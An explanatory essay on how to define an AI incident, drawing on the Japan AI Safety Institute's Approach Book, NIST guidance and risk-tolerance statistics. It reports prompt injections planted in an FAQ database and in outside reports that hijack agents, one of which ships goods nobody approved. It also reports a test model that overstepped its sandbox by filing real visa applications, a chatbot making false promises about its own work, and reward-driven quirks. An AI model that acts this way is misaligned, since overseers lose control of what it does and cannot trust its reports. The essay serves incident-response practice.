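# Defining an AI incident: deviation from ethical norms or safety standards, and how it relates to a cybersecurity incident

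## What counts as an incident, and why AI complicates it

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system unexpectedly departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or an organisation will tolerate. A cybersecurity incident is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks security law or policy. The same event can be both. The institute adds that people often notice an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident before anyone suspects that an AI system is involved.

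The choice of term matters in practice because incident responders usually have procedures for cybersecurity incidents but not for AI incidents. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote in a workshop abstract published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their response plans.

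### Event, malfunction, hazard, near miss, incident

Each time an automatic garage door opens or closes, that is an *event*, something that happened and that somebody could have observed. Most events are routine. If the sensor that should stop the door when something is in the way fails, that is a *malfunction*, because a part no longer does what it was built to do. A door with a dead sensor above a drive where children play is a *hazard*, an event or condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. If the door comes down and narrowly misses a child, that is a *near miss*. If it injures a neighbour's foot, that is an *incident*.

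An incident can happen without a malfunction, as when the owner lowers a working door onto a bicycle. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, treats the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system as alternative routes to harm. It calls the event an incident if harm has occurred and a hazard if harm could plausibly follow.

Other fields define "incident" differently, which causes confusion when people from different fields work together. According to OSHwiki, the EU workplace-safety agency's encyclopedia, a near miss is a kind of incident under ISO 45001, the international standard for safety at work, and an incident that injures somebody is an accident. The glossary in the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Health & Safety Essentials* has a single entry for near misses and incidents, covering events that did no harm, so a chemist who reports an incident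 may be referring to an event in which nobody was hurt.

US agencies writing about AI keep the near miss separate. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), it is an occurrence that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. (The NSA is the National Security Agency and CISA the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the wording in US agency documents from October 2026 where earlier ones wrote "AI".)

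### What security teams protect

Computer security has a similar hierarchy of terms. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, define an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or the installation of an update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power cut qualifies. Only some adverse events are cybersecurity incidents, and identifying them often takes further analysis.

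Security specialists classify possible damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means that nobody has altered information or a system without authority. Availability means that legitimate users can use both when they need them. With a garage door controlled by a phone app, a burglar could violate all three while the door itself worked perfectly. Reading the log of the family's comings and goings would breach confidentiality, adding a phone to the list of those that may open the door would breach integrity, and jamming the signal so that the family can't get in would be an attack on availability.

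Staff in a security operations centre watch for incidents by collecting security telemetry, which is the logs and alerts from networks, machines and accounts. They collect far more than people can read, so software filters it down to an amount that analysts can review, and much of what remains turns out to be harmless.

When a suspected incident looks real, a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) takes over. The team verifies that an incident has happened, gathers evidence, decides what to deal with first, limits the damage, looks for the root cause and gets systems running again. The team may be in-house or hired from outside, and in a small firm one person may do all of this on top of ordinary IT work. Some decisions go to the organisation's leadership, possibly including whether to shut down a critical service.

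### The response cycle

Responders commonly describe their work as a cycle of four stages.

| Stage | What people do | Matching functions in revision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Write the plan, assign roles, set up logging and backups, rehearse | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Monitor, compare logs, decide whether an adverse event meets the criteria for an incident | Detect, Identify (improvement) |
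| Containment, eradication and recovery | Stop the spread, remove malware and stolen access, restore from clean backups | Respond, Recover, Identify (improvement) |
| Review after the incident | Work out what went wrong and change the plan | Identify (improvement) |

The Japanese institute attributes these four stages to revision 3 of NIST's Special Publication 800-61 (Nelson et al., 2025), which is slightly wrong. They come from revision 2, published in 2012. The Japanese text has the same attribution, so the error didn't come from the translation. Revision 3 reproduces the four stages under the label "previous" and maps them onto the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, as shown in the right-hand column above. Govern, Identify and Protect continue whether or not an incident has occurred, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself.

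Nelson and colleagues made the change because incidents had become frequent and slower to recover from. In 2012 they were relatively rare, most were narrow, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, so it made sense to respond, then hold a review, then prepare for the next. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and a team that waits until the end to share its lessons can't use them while they're needed.

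The misattribution matters little, because revision 3 lets organisations use whichever model suits them, and many practitioners still think in four stages. Saul's abstract uses the same four. But the misattribution does distort one comparison. The Japanese institute proposes continuous improvement as one of its additions to the conventional cycle for AI, when revision 3 already includes it throughout. The institute's real addition on this point is the proposal that an AI system should do much of the improving.

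Revision 3 remains the current text. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update to it among future work. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

### The Japanese definition

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, following the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's joint effort on AI governance. Twelve ministries and agencies, including the police and the defence ministry, take part along with five related organisations (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). One of the five, the government technology agency IPA, houses the secretariat. The institute describes its role as supporting public and private efforts to use AI safely.

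The institute published the Approach Book on 9 January 2026 without naming individual authors. The book is mainly for people inside organisations that run AI systems: chief AI officers, chief information security officers, security operations centres, response teams, and lone administrators at small companies who look after both security and AI. It is also meant for policymakers. It is a concept paper, which the institute hopes will serve as "a catalyst and reference", with implementation guides to follow. Its premise is that nobody can prevent every AI incident, so organisations need to get good at noticing and containing them. In *AI-IRS*, a presentation to a NIST workshop, the institute's chief researcher, Nimura (2026), stresses that the framework extends existing incident response and does not replace it.

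The glossary defines an AI incident as an event where an AI system's behaviour "deviates from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways" and in doing so exceeds the risk tolerance of society or of an organisation (the amount of risk they are prepared to accept). It adds that people may not be able to tell at the time that AI is involved. According to the institute, in many cases conventional processes identify the event as a cybersecurity incident, and only the search for a cause suggests an anomaly in the AI.

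The entry directly above this one defines plain "incident" in words the institute took from a US federal law of 2014, which NIST also uses. That entry has a citation, but the one for "AI incident" does not, so the institute presumably wrote that definition itself. The institute also gives no figures for "many cases", so the remark is plausible but rests on the institute's judgement.

The Japanese original, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI インシデントレスポンス・アプローチブック* (2026), differs slightly from the English. It has only a comma between "ethical norms" and "safety standards", so the reader has to infer the "or". It is also closer to saying that nobody can identify AI as the cause when the event occurs, while the English says the event is "not necessarily identifiable as AI-related". The English claim is better, because if a company's chatbot starts insulting customers, its staff can suspect the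 chatbot without a forensic investigation.

### Why AI strains the old words

Security vocabulary developed around attackers. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of a cybersecurity incident, and all seven begin with an attacker's action. AI failures, however, have often involved no attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents an analysis of 169 AI incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021. Of these, 95% were unintentional, so vocabulary that assumes an attacker would have fitted few of them. Today's share could be quite different, because press reports are a poor sample and the analysis predates the wide use of chatbots and AI agents (systems that take actions through tools such as code, browsers or accounts).

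"Malfunction" is also harder to define for AI. The garage-door sensor malfunctioned because it stopped doing the one thing it was built to do. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) count as AI malfunctions hallucination (fluent but made-up output), gaming a goal instead of achieving it, and flattery that feeds a user's delusions. All of these can happen without any component failing. In such cases, the model is running as its developers trained it, and no engineer specified the right answer to the question it was asked.

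AI systems are also hard to investigate. A system in service typically combines a model from one company, adjustments by a second and data from a third. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that the system's output is partly random, so investigators may fail to reproduce the behaviour they are studying. The parts can also change while the system is running.

### What follows from the label

In one of the institute's invented scenarios, a company's customer-service AI starts telling callers that all returns are free. Word spreads on social media, and a surge of return requests brings the warehouse to a halt. The cause is a prompt injection, which is text planted in what an AI system reads so that it follows an attacker's instructions. The attacker hid the text in the company's own database of frequently asked questions, but the staff don't know that. The model's developer reports that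 the model is normal, and the firm that adapted it finds nothing odd in its training logs. The company can't settle who is responsible, so it suspends its AI.

The right response depends on what the organization thinks it is dealing with, and the first decision is whom to call. Once staff declare a cybersecurity incident, the response team starts looking for an intruder. Someone who suspects the AI would also want to call the people who know the model and the data, and they may well work for other companies.

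Responders next have to decide what to switch off. They are used to isolating a device, a server, a network or an account. With an AI system, the sensible unit might be a single data source, an outside service or one function of an agent, and a team that can't find the right unit tends to shut down everything. In the version of the scenario where the response succeeds, monitoring software detects the altered text and the company switches to a backup copy of the questions without interrupting the service. That works because the fault is in the data. If the model had made up the returns policy unprompted, restoring a clean backup would have brought back the same model with the same tendency to invent policies.

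Evidence is the part of an incident that is lost most quickly. Nelson and colleagues want responders to preserve incident data, along with proof of where it came from and that nobody has tampered with it. For an ordinary intrusion, that mostly means logs of connections, logins and files. The Japanese institute also wants records of which documents the system retrieved, which outside services it called, what steps it went through and what data it was trained on. Because the behaviour is so hard to reproduce, a company that did not record these things at the time may never be able to recover them.

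How an event is labeled also helps determine who must be told about it, because notification duties come from particular laws and contracts. For AI, these rules are still taking shape. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that the developer Anthropic disclosed in October. An AI model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's task force on AI then announced that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, but it did not appoint an official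 to design the disclosure process until some days later. The day after that appointment, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government.

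## Unexpected deviation from ethical norms or safety standards

An event is an AI incident in the Japanese sense only if the problem lies in how an AI system behaved and that behaviour deviates unexpectedly from an ethical norm or safety standard. The deviation must also exceed what society or the organisation tolerates, but this matters only if the event meets the other conditions.

### The AI system has to do something

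In another of the Japan AI Safety Institute's invented scenarios, a manufacturer's AI agent reads outside reports, plans production and ships goods. One of the reports contains a prompt injection, and the agent follows it. The warehouse line starts up at night, and by the time staff notice, a shipment that nobody approved has left. The event meets the behaviour condition because the agent issued the order.

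If attackers had taken the agent offline instead, the manufacturer would have had a cybersecurity incident but not an AI incident. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) lists both erroneous judgments and downtime from cyberattacks as dangers to businesses that depend on AI. Only the erroneous judgments are behaviour, because a system does not act while it is down.

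Theft of a model doesn't meet the condition either, because the model itself does nothing when a thief copies its weights (the numbers that training produces, which determine how the model responds). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lists unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. A developer could therefore have to report a theft in California that isn't an AI incident under the Japanese definition. If the thief altered the weights and the model then started giving dangerous advice, it would be an incident under both the California law and the Japanese definition.

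An AI incident needs no attacker, because the condition concerns only what the system did. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes security (protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders) from safety (protecting outsiders from the AI system). In the institute's remaining scenario, which involves no attack, a provider adapts a model for a client using data from several sources, some of it mislabelled, and the client's AI passes wrong instructions to a business partner.

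An AI incident doesn't require completed harm. If monitoring software blocks the warehouse agent's order before anything ships, the agent has still deviated by issuing an order that nobody authorised. The usual definition of a cybersecurity incident similarly includes imminent danger to information or systems.

### The behaviour has to break a norm

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which few, if any, ethical norms for chatbots would permit. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses this case, among others, to illustrate its study of AI incidents.

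The increase in goblin mentions by OpenAI's models is a case that does not meet this criterion. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward scored answers with goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them. The pattern then spread to responses where users had not selected the personality, partly because model-written text full of creatures went back into the training data.

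This was not an AI incident, because no ethical norm or safety standard forbids goblin metaphors. It was unexpected, however. OpenAI did not intend it and did not notice it at first, and finding the cause took months.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which told the model never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. After that, an irrelevant mention of goblins in Codex was a deviation from the model's instructions, although it was no more unethical than before.

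### What people compare the behaviour with

Whether something is a deviation depends on the baseline, and there are at least five kinds.

A *specification* sets out what one particular system should do. The Codex instruction is an example, and an irrelevant mention of a pigeon deviates from it. Specifications are usually the easiest baseline to check, but a breach can be trivial.

A *safety standard* sets requirements for a whole class of systems. For the most capable general models, the closest thing to one is the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It covers four areas of risk, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A model that coached someone through making a nerve agent would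 clearly fall within its scope. But the code calls on companies to assess and reduce such risks, so it is less of a pass-or-fail test for individual outputs than a standard for electrical plugs is for individual plugs.

Some developers publish *behaviour rules* for all their models. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises them around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on something in the background and gave delivery times. After hours of waiting, the user learned that it couldn't do the work at all. ChatGPT's false promises were a deviation from the honesty rules.

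*Law* is an awkward baseline because laws bind people and companies, not models. Some laws do describe AI behaviour, however. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Finally, a *social norm* is what a community regards as acceptable, whether or not it is written down. The AI Incident Database uses a classification scheme from MIT's AI Risk Repository that includes content that "violates community norms", with profanity, inflammatory political speech and pornography as examples. A homework helper that swears at pupils would deviate from a social norm, though the same words might be acceptable in an app for writing crime novels.

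The same output can meet one baseline and deviate from another. One of Sheahan's users asked for a macro to delete selected data from an Excel sheet, which could have meant clearing certain cells or removing whole rows. ChatGPT supplied code that removed whole rows, and the user lost all the data. On one reading, the macro did what the user had asked for, but the response broke the Model Spec, which called on the model to state its assumptions and ask when a request was unclear. Another user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT helped with increasingly harsh tactics. It followed the user's instructions but broke a rule against negativity toward individuals.

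A third user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan thinks the reply probably complied with the Model Spec. But the request was an attempt to violate OpenAI's usage policy, a separate set of rules for customers.

The standards themselves also change. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help, which Sheahan classed as a borderline breach of a rule against redundant text. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the October update then retired much of the detailed guidance on style. If that rule was retired too, the same eight messages would no longer be a deviation. Anyone who records an AI incident should therefore note which document the behaviour departed from, and which version.

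The Japanese definition mentions only ethical norms and safety standards. Most of a developer's behaviour rules fit under one or the other, and illegal behaviour usually violates one of them too. Breaking any other instruction in a specification counts only if the instruction had an ethical or safety purpose. For example, an agent that exceeds its spending limit meets the definition because the limit exists to prevent damage, but a coding tool that mentions a pigeon against instructions does not.

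### Whose expectations count

SB 53 illustrates the unexpectedness condition with an exception for deception of a developer, which doesn't count as an incident if it occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Suppose testers build a scenario to find out whether a model will lie to them, and it does. The model has broken a norm of honesty, but the lie doesn't meet the condition because the testers were trying to elicit it. If the model told its developer the same lie in ordinary use, the condition would be met.

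Most cases are less clear, because the Japan AI Safety Institute does not specify who has to find the behaviour unexpected. Its Japanese text uses the phrase 想定外の形で, roughly "in a form outside what was assumed", which also does not specify whose assumptions count. In the warehouse scenario, the developer reports that the model is normal, while the company that supplied the agent calls the command unexpected. The manufacturer's staff find out only after the goods have gone.

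Users' reactions are useful for detecting problems. Sheahan had AI models search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and these were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. But some of the violations seemed to be imperceptible to the users, and the user who wanted to make a girl cry got the help they had asked for. Neither kind of case would count as an incident if the definition required the user to be surprised.

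The general public's expectations are a worse standard for deciding what counts as unexpected. Most people know little about what a given system is for, and their expectations change with the news. If everyone came to expect chatbots to make things up, made-up medical advice would no longer be unexpected, but it would be just as dangerous.

Whether a deviation is unexpected could instead be judged by what the designers foresaw, since they know the system best. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that developers can foresee malfunctions that lay users can't be expected to spot, and that developers and deployers should therefore be responsible for preventing them. That seems right about responsibility, but using the designers' foresight to define incidents would perversely exclude any caused by faults the developer knew about before release.

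The remaining possibility is the operator, the organisation that uses the system. The institute discusses a legal rule that points towards the operator, Article 8 of the UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting, which applies when an automated system does something unexpected while making or carrying out a contract. The expectations that count are those of the party to whom the law attributes the action, which by default is whoever uses the system for that purpose. If that party could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party can't rely on the action. The rule covers contract disputes, not incidents, but it shows one way to decide whose expectations count.

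The operator is the best choice for incidents too. It decides what the system is for and may access, and its staff must decide whether to call the response team. The institute worries that if everybody instead assumes that users know AI is unpredictable and should have expected surprises, too much of the responsibility would fall on users.

### When the same question gets different answers

"Unexpected" is difficult to apply to a system that may answer the same question differently each time, even if the operator judges what counts as unexpected. Microsoft explains in a post on AI incidents that the cause of a harmful output is a probability distribution rather than a line of code.

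Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 replies. A tester who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). The tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one dangerous answer. If the chatbot then gives a million replies a day in service, about 100 of them will be dangerous. Anyone who knows the rate can predict that daily total, even though any single reply is very unlikely to be dangerous.

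If "expected" means "predicted", a dangerous answer could be expected in a day's worth of replies but not in a single reply, and the definition doesn't specify which to consider. The same problem arises with repairs. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends a watch period after each stage of a fix because a single clean test is weak evidence that the fix worked.

It makes more sense to read "expected" as "permitted by the operator". A shopkeeper expects some shoplifting and can even budget for it, but doesn't permit it. Similarly, an operator can know that its chatbot will sometimes give dangerous answers without having authorised any of them.

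The institute's position practically requires this reading. It tells organisations to assume that AI incidents will happen. If predicting a behaviour were enough to make it "expected", an organisation that followed this advice could never have an incident. In the slides for his NIST talk, Nimura says that nobody can fully characterise an AI system before deployment, and that 1 to 33% of prompt injections get past an agent's defences. An operator who has seen those figures can predict that somebody will eventually hijack its agent, but it would be absurd to say that the hijacking was therefore expected and not an incident.

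Under this reading, operators have to decide in advance, ideally in writing, what the system may do, such as which orders the agent may place and which topics the chatbot should refuse. Otherwise, staff will have to work out after the event what the company would have permitted, when the company may have reasons to prefer a particular answer.

### Harm from a system that works, and harm from misuse

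People can do harm with an AI system that works perfectly, and many do it on purpose. The AI Incident Database page that describes the MIT scheme shows 988 labelled incidents. In 560 the harm was an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, in 416 it was an expected one, and 12 were unclear. A naive reading of a definition limited to unexpected events would exclude the 416 expected cases, which are 42% of the collection.

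The problem also seems to be growing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* shows that the share of intentionally caused incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This fits the much older sample in Brennen's guidebook, where nearly all the incidents were unintentional. Software assigned the labels, and the database relies on voluntary reports, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

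Reading "expected" as "permitted by the operator" resolves much of this problem. The database's labels count an outcome as expected if anyone was pursuing it, including a criminal. If someone gets a public chatbot to explain how to make a bomb, the labels count that outcome as expected, even though the company that runs the chatbot never permitted it. The chatbot's answer also breaks a safety rule, so this kind of misuse can be an AI incident.

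Other misuse falls outside the definition because the AI doesn't deviate from a norm, so there is no need to ask what was expected. When ChatGPT polished the plea for a gift card, it produced an ordinary message, and any wrong lay in what the user meant to do with it. Sheahan calls this human misuse rather than AI misbehaviour. The same applies to a scammer who runs a model on their own computer, except that the scammer is also the operator and has permitted everything. Classifying these cases differently doesn't reduce the harm to victims, and an organisation may want a plan for them whatever it calls them. NIST intends to cover AI misuse and malfunction in one set of recommendations, separately from attacks on AI systems.

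Systems that work as designed are harder to classify. Allmendinger and colleagues describe changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. The new algorithms may well have ranked pages as their engineers intended.

Still, developers can approve a design without approving everything it produces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can carry out its task effectively and still cause what its designers were trying to avoid, because the goal they gave it left out something important. The goblins are a harmless example. The reward for nerdiness favoured playful answers, as intended, but nobody at OpenAI had asked for goblins. If Google did not mean to deprive independent outlets of readers, then the loss of traffic was unexpected in the relevant sense, even if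 all the code worked.

This reply doesn't answer the objection when an operator foresees the harm and goes ahead anyway. A lender might discover that its model unfairly rejects applicants from one district and keep using it because it makes money. The behaviour is unethical, but the lender has permitted it, so it isn't an AI incident by the Japanese definition. Definitions based on harm, such as the OECD's, can include such a case.

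The gap matters less for incident response than it would for a law. Response teams exist to discover and stop what their organisation doesn't want to happen. They could do little about a policy that management has knowingly adopted, which is a matter for regulators and courts.

The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the deviation must be unexpected. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Release of the AI Incident Response Approach Book* attributes AI incidents to malfunctions *or* unexpected behaviour (誤作動や想定外の挙動). On that wording, a malfunction could count even if the operator had foreseen and tolerated it. The glossary has no such alternative, and it should take precedence because it is the actual definition.

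### Norms that are vague or conflict

The other serious complaint is that "ethical norms" is too vague to base a procedure on. People disagree about ethics, and even norms that everyone accepts can conflict. For example, a chatbot should help its users but not help them hurt others, and many requests for dating advice fall somewhere between the two.

Writing the norms down doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI has spent years on the Model Spec, and the current version includes a chain of command that determines which instructions apply when they conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the document solid overall but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases.

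Security teams already work with norms that vary between organisations. The standard definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of an organisation's acceptable use policy, and conduct that a university accepts may be grounds for dismissal at a bank. This causes little trouble, because each team can look up its own policy. For AI, an organisation can likewise list the documents it will treat as its ethical norms and safety standards, decide which prevails in a conflict, and name a person to settle whatever the documents leave open. Many cases will be clear enough not to need that person, as when a chatbot told a student to die.

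A definition that left out ethics would also be worse. Microsoft notes that dangerous instructions and content that targets particular groups don't fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity or availability. A team with no category for such harms will file them under "other" and lose track of them.

The drawback is that two companies with different lists of norms can disagree about whether the same output was an incident, and a company can leave out norms it finds inconvenient. Such disagreement is manageable in a public database. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They consider conflicting definitions more serious, because a definition determines what somebody is obliged to do.

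## Tolerated risk and when errors become an incident

The last condition of the Japanese definition is that the deviation must exceed the risk tolerance of society or an organisation. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer without its operator's permission meets all the other conditions. Without the last one, the operator of a large chatbot would have incidents constantly, because every such system gets some answers wrong. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of an AI risk management framework that the agency is now revising, warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because it may use up resources that an organisation needs for its worst problems.

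### What risk tolerance means

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the international standard ISO 31073 unchanged, defines risk tolerance as the "readiness to bear the residual risk" to achieve one's objectives. Residual risk is what remains after an organisation has addressed a risk. For a chatbot, the measures taken would include safety training and filters, and the residual risk is that harmful answers still get through.

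Under the standard, this readiness can belong to an organisation or to an "interested party", which includes anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are. A chatbot's users therefore have their own risk tolerances, as do people who never use it but are affected by what it tells others.

A tolerance can be precise. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives the invented example of a retailer that accepts website outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of its customers. In another example, a university accepts that up to 10% of students' laptops will go missing, but only if it bans students from storing the university's sensitive data on them.

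The definition of a cybersecurity incident, unlike that of an AI incident, has no tolerance condition. Stealing a laptop endangers the information on it, so the theft is a cybersecurity incident even if the university is within its 10% tolerance. An AI system's deviation is an AI incident only if it exceeds what is tolerated.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's definition includes no numerical threshold, and NIST doesn't prescribe one. Where a sector has no guidelines, NIST expects each organisation to define a reasonable tolerance, because the right level depends on the use. An error rate that nobody would notice in film recommendations could kill people in drug dose recommendations.

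### Twenty harmful answers a day

Suppose a chatbot gives 2,000,000 answers a day and its operator tolerates one harmful answer in 100,000. A chatbot performing at exactly that level would give an average of 20 harmful answers a day, but chance alone would produce more than 20 on about 44% of days. An operator that declared an incident on each of those days would keep its response team busy almost every other day, usually with nothing new to find.

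A Poisson model, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events, shows how much the count should vary. With an average of 20, the probability of exactly *k* harmful answers in a day is 20^k × e^(−20) / k!. Adding this up for every *k* from 26 upwards gives about 0.11, so a day with 26 or more should happen about once every nine days. The probability of 35 or more is about 0.0015, so an alarm set at 35 would still sound falsely about once every two years.

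A higher threshold means fewer false alarms, but the operator also misses more real changes:

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms if the average is still 20 | Chance of sounding on a given day if the average has risen to 25 | Chance if it has doubled to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | One day in 9 | 45% | 99% |
| 30 | One day in 46 | 18% | 96% |
| 35 | One day in 670 | 3% | 81% |

An alarm at 35 would catch a doubling within a day or two. A rise to 25 a day would typically go unnoticed for about a month, by which time the chatbot would have given about 150 more harmful answers than usual. To catch smaller rises like this, the operator can also check monthly totals. It should expect 600 harmful answers over 30 days, with a standard deviation of about 25, so a total of 750 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

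Even an alarm at 35 doesn't prove that anything has changed. If the rate really doubled about once a year and stayed high long enough for the alarm to detect it, about a third of alarms would be false.

The weakest assumption behind these figures is that harmful answers are independent of one another. A trick for getting past the filters can spread on social media, and a user who has obtained one harmful answer may well ask for more. Suppose harmful answers always came in batches of five. The average would still be 20 a day, but seven batches would be enough to reach 35, and the chance of seven or more in a day is about 0.11. The same alarm would then sound falsely about every nine days instead of every two years.

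The model also assumes that the average number of harmful answers stays the same from day to day. Individual answers don't have to be equally risky, but the number of answers and the mix of questions should be fairly stable. If traffic doubled to 4,000,000 answers a day, the operator should expect 40 harmful ones, and the alarm would sound on 81% of days even though the chatbot was no worse than before. The limit should rise and fall with traffic.

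Finally, the model assumes that the operator counts every harmful answer. If its filters catch only half of them, it will see about 10 a day and should set the alarm at 21 for a similar rate of false alarms. If it then improves the filters, the count will rise even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Public statistics have the same problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* points out that raw incident counts don't separate how readily people report incidents, how much AI is used and how often each use causes harm.

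### A steady rate can still be too high

The alarm tests whether the rate of harmful answers has changed, but the Poisson model can't show whether the usual rate is acceptable. Twenty harmful answers a day add up to 7,300 a year. Perhaps nobody minds if they are swear words in an app for adults, but if they are wrong drug doses, the operator should probably not be running the chatbot, even if the daily count is steady.

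The standard's definition of monitoring covers both questions because it refers to change from the performance level "required or expected", and those two levels can be far apart. Suppose the operator's limit is 20 harmful answers a day, but the chatbot normally gives only two. If it gave ten one day, something would almost certainly have gone wrong, and the operator should find out what. But ten is still within the limit, so the increase would be a useful warning and not yet an AI incident in the Japanese sense.

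The opposite case is more dangerous. A chatbot that has given 200 harmful answers a day since launch exceeds the tolerance tenfold, but an alarm based on its past counts would almost never sound because the count hasn't changed. Staff may also have come to see 200 as normal. An operator therefore needs to compare the count with the written limit as well as with last month's figures.

### When one event is enough

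Counting events works for minor, frequent harms, but a single grave harm can exceed the tolerance. In Quinn and colleagues' example, a university's leaders tolerate missing laptops but no loss of sensitive data, so the first such loss exceeds their tolerance. A chatbot's operator could likewise tolerate 20 rude answers a day but not a single set of working instructions for a nerve agent.

It is very hard to show by counting cases that a grave harm is rare enough. Suppose the operator would tolerate one gravely harmful answer in a billion, or one every 500 days at 2,000,000 answers a day. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, it would need about 3 billion answers without a case. That would take about four years, and few models stay in service that long.

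One bad event, however, can be quite informative. If the chatbot met the limit of one in a billion, the chance of such an answer in its first week would be only about 1.4%. Apart from the harm the answer could do, seeing one that early should make the operator suspect that the true rate is higher.

Severity also depends on the setting. Microsoft contrasts inaccurate medical guidance with inaccurate trivia, and recommends weighing the field of use, the people affected and the nature of the content, as well as the number of records. An operator could therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm. A single score would require the operator to decide how to weigh different harms against each other, such as insults and a wrong dose.

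The people who maintain incident databases have avoided that decision. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a severity scale with measurable criteria for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, but its developers don't claim that a given level is equally bad across the ten. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These scales rate harm after the event. An operator could borrow the categories but would still have to choose the level at which it calls the response team.

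### An organisation that tolerates everything

One objection is that an organisation with a high enough tolerance would never have an incident. If the operator raised its limit to one harmful answer in 1,000, the chatbot could give about 2,000 harmful answers a day and still be within the operator's tolerance.

Organisations sometimes have good reasons to change their limits. Quinn and colleagues describe how staff who can't bring a risk within tolerance by reducing it or sharing it, for instance through insurance, may ask management to revisit the tolerance itself. This is sensible while a project is still being planned, but raising the tolerance after a week of dangerous answers would be a way to remove the incident from the records. An organisation can guard against this by dating its limits and judging each event by the limit in force when it happened.

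The standard partly answers the objection by defining risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and by keeping accepted risks subject to monitoring and review. A company that has never measured how often its chatbot gives harmful answers can't claim to have accepted that risk. This addresses negligence but not callousness, since a company could measure the rate, find it appalling and accept it anyway.

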